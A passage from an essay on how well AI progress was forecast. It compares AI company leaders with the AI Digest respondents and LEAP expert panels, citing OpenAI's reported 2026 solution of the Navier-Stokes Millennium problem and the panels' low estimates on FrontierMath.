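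Hassabis may have been closer because he knew what his researchers were working on. But the speed of progress surprised people at the leading companies too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved problems after hearing rumors that others had solved two. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of its researchers. If Brown had joined a panel in August, his inside knowledge might have made little difference to his forecast.

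Company leaders may also nearly always predict fast progress and have happened to be right this time, like the reckless economists who had predicted a crash. Such people do worse when progress is slow, as the XPT's questions on climate technology show. Anyone who trusted the most enthusiastic voices on green hydrogen in 2022, rather than the superforecasters, would have been further from the truth. We have only a few years of scored forecasts about AI, all from a period of rapid improvement, so we can't yet tell whether the optimists judged AI well or would have predicted fast progress regardless.

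The AI Digest respondents' forecasts are better evidence that expecting fast progress was reasonable. The respondents gave numbers and ranges in advance, and most of them had no AI company to promote. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about technology, but they didn't guess too high on everything. Their revenue forecasts were much too low, even though they were unusually bullish.

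Many LEAP panelists who gave low forecasts for the Millennium problems pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Relying on past rates served the forecasters Philip Tetlock called "foxes" well in politics, but it works badly when the cause of those rates is changing. The number of problems solved had depended on how many brilliant mathematicians worked on them, but by September 2026 OpenAI could run as many as 10,000 AI agents at once.

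This doesn't make company leaders reliable forecasters. LEAP's experts were ten points too low on FrontierMath, whereas Musk expected AI to surpass every living person within about a year. The panel's errors are also easier to adjust for. Readers who know that its medians have been low can look at its higher forecasts, such as the score that the median expert gave AI a one-in-four chance of passing. They can't adjust a phrase like "increasingly likely" in the same way. Amodei's deadline is the end of 2027, when LEAP's forecasts for that year can also be checked.
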